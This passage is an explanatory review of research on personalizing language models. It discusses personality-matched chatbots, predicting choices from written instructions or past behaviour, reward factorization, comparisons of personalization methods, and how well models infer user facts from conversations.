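In *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026), 150 American adults filled in the Mini-IPIP, a Big Five questionnaire with four items per trait, then spent up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot's instructions made it low, medium or high on all five traits at once, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. Fifty people used each version.

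The researchers scored how well each user matched the chatbot by the distance between their two profiles:

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{t}(P_t - C_t)^2}}{\sqrt{80}}$$

Here *P* is the user's score on a trait, from 1 to 5, and *C* is the chatbot's, which is 1, 3 or 5. The largest possible distance is √80, so the match runs from 0 to 1.

The participants' average scores were 4.08 for openness, 3.73 for conscientiousness, 2.63 for extraversion, 4.02 for agreeableness and 3.48 for emotional stability. A person with exactly these scores would have a match score of 0.80 with the medium chatbot, 0.62 with the high one and 0.34 with the low one. Because most people score near the middle of the scales or a little above it, the match score depends mainly on which chatbot a person got.

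That makes its relation to the ratings hard to interpret, because people liked the medium chatbot best. The first two rows of the table use a scale from 1 to 5, and the others a scale from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intelligence | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Resemblance to a human | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Enjoyment | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to use it | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
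| Trust | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |

The medium chatbot was also the most likeable. It scored clearly higher than the low one on every measure, but clearly higher than the high one only on intelligence and likeability. Some participants called the low chatbot flat, and one compared the high one to "a teenage cheerleader". People of any personality can have these reactions.

Better-matched users gave higher ratings on all six measures, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30. Once Rahman and Desai accounted for which chatbot people had used, the match explained only another 0.9 to 2.5 per cent of the variation in five of the ratings. The effect was statistically significant only for trust, and barely so (*p* = 0.049), without a correction for testing several ratings. Rahman and Desai rightly point out that a larger sample might detect small effects that theirs missed. But the estimate for trust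 implies that raising the match by 0.1 would raise trust by only about 0.14 points on a seven-point scale.

They then used k-means to cluster people by their distance from the chatbot on each trait, and settled on three clusters:

| Cluster | Users | Average match | Chatbot they used |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Well aligned | 62 | 0.72 | 77% medium |
| Misaligned on extraversion | 39 | 0.50 | 92% high |
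| Misaligned on everything | 49 | 0.29 | 98% low |

The well-aligned users gave higher ratings than the globally misaligned users on all six measures, and higher ratings than the extraversion cluster on intelligence, trust and likeability. But the three clusters almost match the three experimental groups. The extraversion cluster stands out on that trait because the participants were on average rather introverted and the high chatbot was as extraverted as possible.

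Within that cluster, people with a better match trusted the chatbot more, with a correlation of 0.41. Compatibility could explain this, but so could the way people use rating scales. Matching the high chatbot means giving yourself high scores on everything, and people who rate themselves highly may also rate a chatbot highly. The low chatbot could be used to check this, because matching it requires low self-ratings. If compatibility matters, the people who rate themselves lowest should like that chatbot most.

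### Written instructions against past choices

Unlike these two studies, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) recorded choices between alternatives, which preference training uses. It also compared two ways of telling an AI system what a person wants. The 267 American participants chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, such as a sure $3 or an 80 per cent chance of $4. Each person then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf, and made 13 new choices. Real payments depended on the answers.

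Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's new choices from either their written instructions or their 13 earlier choices. It was right 74 per cent of the time with the earlier choices and 71 per cent with the instructions. The earlier choices gave better predictions for 46 per cent of people and the instructions for 28 per cent, with ties for the rest. These individual results are noisy, because the three-point difference in accuracy is only 0.4 of a question out of 13, but the average advantage of earlier choices across all participants was statistically significant.

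The problem was mostly in the instructions people wrote, which only partly predicted even the choices they had just made and could see while writing. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, the predictions were about as good as those made from the choices themselves.

Past choices had the largest advantage over instructions for people whose choices break the textbook rules. For example, someone might take a sure $3 over an 80 per cent chance of $4, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4 to a 25 per cent chance of $3. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so a consistent person would pick the $3 option both times or the $4 option both times. Instructions and choices worked equally well for people who never showed such reversals, but choices were six points better for those who showed them most often.

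When participants had to pick one of the two agents, 61 per cent picked the one with their past choices, and 36 per cent of all participants picked the agent that went on to do worse for them. The two agents disagreed on 26 per cent of the choices. When Claude had both the past choices and the written instructions, it followed the instructions in 66 per cent of these cases, and so did worse than with the past choices alone. GPT-5.4 gave more weight to the past choices and did about as well with both sources as with past choices alone.

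The participants had also completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, but their scores explained almost nothing about how predictable they were. People one standard deviation more extraverted were 1.3 points harder to predict, a result significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level, and the other four traits had no detectable effect. Ellis and Huang used the scores only as statistical controls. They compared choices with instructions, but didn't test whether traits predicted which lotteries people chose or build an agent that knew only a person's traits. The weak correlations that Becker and colleagues found between traits and risk-taking suggest that such an agent would have done badly.

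A very short description fitted to people's choices did well, however. Economists often describe attitudes to risk with two numbers, a risk aversion ρ and a precision μ. An amount of money *x* is worth *x* to the power 1 − ρ, divided by 1 − ρ, and a lottery's expected utility *EU* is the average of these values weighted by their probabilities. The chance of choosing lottery *A* over *B* is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\mu\,[EU(A) - EU(B)]\big)$$

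This is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected utility as the reward. For a typical participant (ρ = 0.34, μ = 5.9), it predicts a choice of the sure $3 over the 80 per cent chance of $4 in 63 per cent of cases. The predicted share is 24 per cent for someone with no risk aversion and 96 per cent for someone with a ρ of 0.8.

Ellis and Huang estimated the two numbers for each person from the first 13 choices and used them to predict about 75 per cent of the later ones, as many as Claude, a frontier model, predicted from the full list. The method works this well partly because the only things that matter in a lottery are sums of money and probabilities, and economists already know a good formula for combining these.

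### A short vector fitted to preferences

Nobody has a comparable formula for text. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, therefore have a program learn the relevant features from many users' choices. They assume that people's tastes differ along only a few dimensions, and cite research on music in support. Each user's reward function is then a weighted sum of a few base reward functions that all users share:

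$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{ij}\, \phi_j(x, y)$$

The functions φ score a response *y* to a prompt *x*, and λ contains the weights for user *i*. Suppose there are two base functions, one for warmth and one for length. A long, warm reply scores 1 for warmth and 2 for length, and a short, plain one scores 0 for both. For a user with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the difference in reward is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so this user picks the long reply 62 per cent of the time. A user with weights of 0.2 and 1 picks it 90 per cent of the time.

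To learn the base functions, the researchers need several people to judge the same pairs of responses. The judgements form a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds rough weights and scores whose products approximate the table. A neural network then learns to produce the scores from the text, while the program adjusts the scores and weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

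As in factor analysis, many different sets of axes fit the choices equally well, so a single weight may not mean anything to a person. Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on each function and asked it to name the function. Some of the names were sensible, such as "informal versus formal" and "concise versus elaborate".

For each new user, the system only has to estimate a vector of weights, because the base functions stay fixed. This is an ordinary logistic regression on the user's choices, and 10 to 20 comparisons are usually enough. The program chooses each comparison to reduce the uncertainty in the weights. If earlier choices have already made it clear that a user likes short replies, the program shows two replies that differ in some other way. In simulations, 15 comparisons chosen like this were as informative as more than 40 chosen at random.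 The system can then write several replies and show the one with the highest reward for that user, without retraining the language model.

Chidambaram and colleagues used the same arithmetic for their simulated personalities, multiplying a user's vector by a phrase's scores. The vectors are also of similar length, since the Big Five has five traits and Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit, in one test, from more than six base functions. But a trait profile describes how a person answers a questionnaire about themselves, while the weights in λ are chosen to best predict the person's choices between responses. To use a trait profile in the same way, somebody would have to work out how each trait changes each weight.

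Researchers could test the personality label directly by giving a few hundred people both an IPIP questionnaire and a set of comparisons, then measuring how much of the variation in the fitted weights the five traits predict on new people. A questionnaire would be a useful starting point for new users if the traits predicted 30 per cent of the variation, but hardly worth filling in if they predicted 2 per cent.

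People can read and correct a trait profile, and it means the same thing in any product. The weights mean nothing without their base functions, and they can't express a taste that those functions leave out. If the functions cover only tone and length, the choices of a user who cares mostly about having sources named will look inconsistent.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts with two answers and picked the better one. The program used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, volunteers chose between an answer from GPT-4o and a version of it adapted to them, without knowing that anything had changed. They preferred the adapted answer 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57.4 to 76.6). This is a good result for base functions learned entirely from simulated users.

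As in the experiment with three students, nobody got answers adapted to somebody else, so the gain may not have come from personalization. If most people like answers slightly shorter than GPT-4o's, they would often prefer the output of a program that shortened every answer, even if it used no information about them.

The result with real people is also well below the result with simulated users. With the same kind of base functions, simulated users preferred the adapted answers 83 per cent of the time after ten comparisons and 85 per cent after twenty. The advantage over the 50 per cent expected from guessing was only about half as large with real people, though the baselines weren't identical.

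Another simulation repeated Ellis and Huang's test of instructions against choices. Participants in PRISM had written instructions describing the assistant they wanted. Answers based on these instructions beat ordinary answers 61.9 per cent of the time, while answers based on five comparisons won 76.7 per cent of the time and those based on ten won 80.2 per cent. Choices also worked better than instructions in the lottery experiment, but here a language model both played the users and judged the answers. PRISM's participants had rarely judged the same responses, so the researchers used a model to generate the missing judgements.

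### Eight methods on three datasets

How much personalisation can help depends on how far users disagree. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call this the room for personalisation. It is the gap between how well one shared model predicts a user's choices and how consistently that user chooses. They compared eight methods on three datasets with very different amounts of room:

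| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which any users disagree | How often the majority's choice is right for a user |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated personas | 100% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models acting as users | 87% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 human annotators | 49% | 81–87% |

On the two synthetic datasets, performance differed between methods by up to 36 per cent where users disagreed strongly. Training a separate reward model for each user worked well, but training one reward model on everyone's choices, with a learned code for each user, worked best, by up to 6 per cent. The worst personalised method was to put three of the user's similar past comparisons in a language model's prompt, which barely beat guessing. However, the model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which is old and small. A stronger model would probably make better use of the examples, as Claude did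 with the lotteries.

TL;DR is the only one of the three datasets with human users. Its annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts, and all the methods except the prompt-based one performed about equally well. The majority's choice already matched each annotator's more than 80 per cent of the time, and people aren't perfectly consistent, so there was little room for improvement. Five annotators judging one kind of text can't show how much people disagree about assistants in general. The synthetic datasets can't either, because their designers decided how much the users would disagree. P-SOUPS, for example, has personas with opposite tastes in expertise, detail and style.

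Dong and colleagues also tried to serve a new user by finding the most similar existing user and borrowing that person's reward model. This resembles assigning people to preference classes, and it was only slightly better than using a single model for everyone. A method that had learned across users how to generalise from a few examples did much better. With 30 to 300 comparisons from the new user, it came close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on that user's full data. Eight existing users may be too few to contain a good match, so more classes could help. Still, making 30 comparisons takes about as much effort as filling in a short personality questionnaire.

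When the researchers took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and trained it further on one user's choices, its scores in those areas fell by up to 20 per cent. The drop occurred on the synthetic datasets but hardly at all on TL;DR, where individual tastes were close to the majority's. Users with unusual tastes therefore have the most to gain from a personal model, but they also risk the largest drop in its safety and reasoning.

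### Real conversations and human judges

A system that doesn't ask for comparisons has to infer what a user is like from earlier conversations. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, examined how well this works on 550 conversations by 50 users, taken from existing chatbot logs. They collected human judgements on each of three stages: 5,949 on the facts a model inferred about the user, 11,919 on whether a fact was relevant to a new request, and 1,101 on the finished answers. The users are anonymous, so other people had to judge on their behalf.

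The first stage was harder with real conversations than with synthetic ones. Annotators rejected or doubted an additional 22 per cent of the inferred facts. In just over half of the doubtful cases, the model had generalised too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. In another 16 per cent, it had mistaken details of the task for facts about the user, as when it inferred from a fictional cover letter that the user had worked in marketing for five years. A system that infers personality from conversations can make the same mistakes, such as concluding that a user is cheerful because they asked for help with a cheerful wedding speech.

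Some of these errors are easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgements and had the language model revise the facts it flagged. In a trial with 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58 to over 90 per cent.

At the second stage, models marked 20 to 40 per cent more facts as relevant than people did. Some facts about a user have no bearing on a request. A software developer's job, for example, should usually make no difference to the answer when they ask for a soup recipe. The five models agreed strongly with one another about relevance, but each agreed less with the human annotators than the annotators agreed among themselves. Averaging several models' judgements therefore wouldn't remove the error, because they all mark too many facts as relevant.

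At the last stage, the models received relevant facts and wrote a personalised answer. People preferred it to a generic answer in 45.4 per cent of cases and judged it no better in the other 54.6 per cent. Whether the facts helped on balance depends on how many of those 54.6 per cent were ties. Model judges scored personalised answers much higher than people did, and their scores matched people's ratings poorly. Even the scores from reward models trained on the human ratings correlated only modestly with those ratings.

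One likely reason is that a model judge is given the user's profile with the answer and can easily check whether the answer uses it, while a person considers whether the answer is good. An assistant that opens a recipe with "since you're a Java developer" has plainly used the profile, but most people would prefer the recipe without that opening.

This matters for any result in which a model is given the profile and also scores the answers, including Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated win rates. Such scores can still show which of two methods better recovers the preferences of simulated users, because the profile defines those preferences. They are weak evidence of how much a real user would gain, and the fall from about 84 to 67 per cent in Shenfeld and colleagues' own tests suggests that the difference between simulated and real gains can be large.

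This problem is especially likely with personality profiles. A judge model told that a user is extraverted will probably give a high score to a lively answer that suggests inviting friends, and the same association may have led another model to write that answer. As with PACIFIC's answer key, high scores would then show only that the two models associate extraversion with the same preferences.
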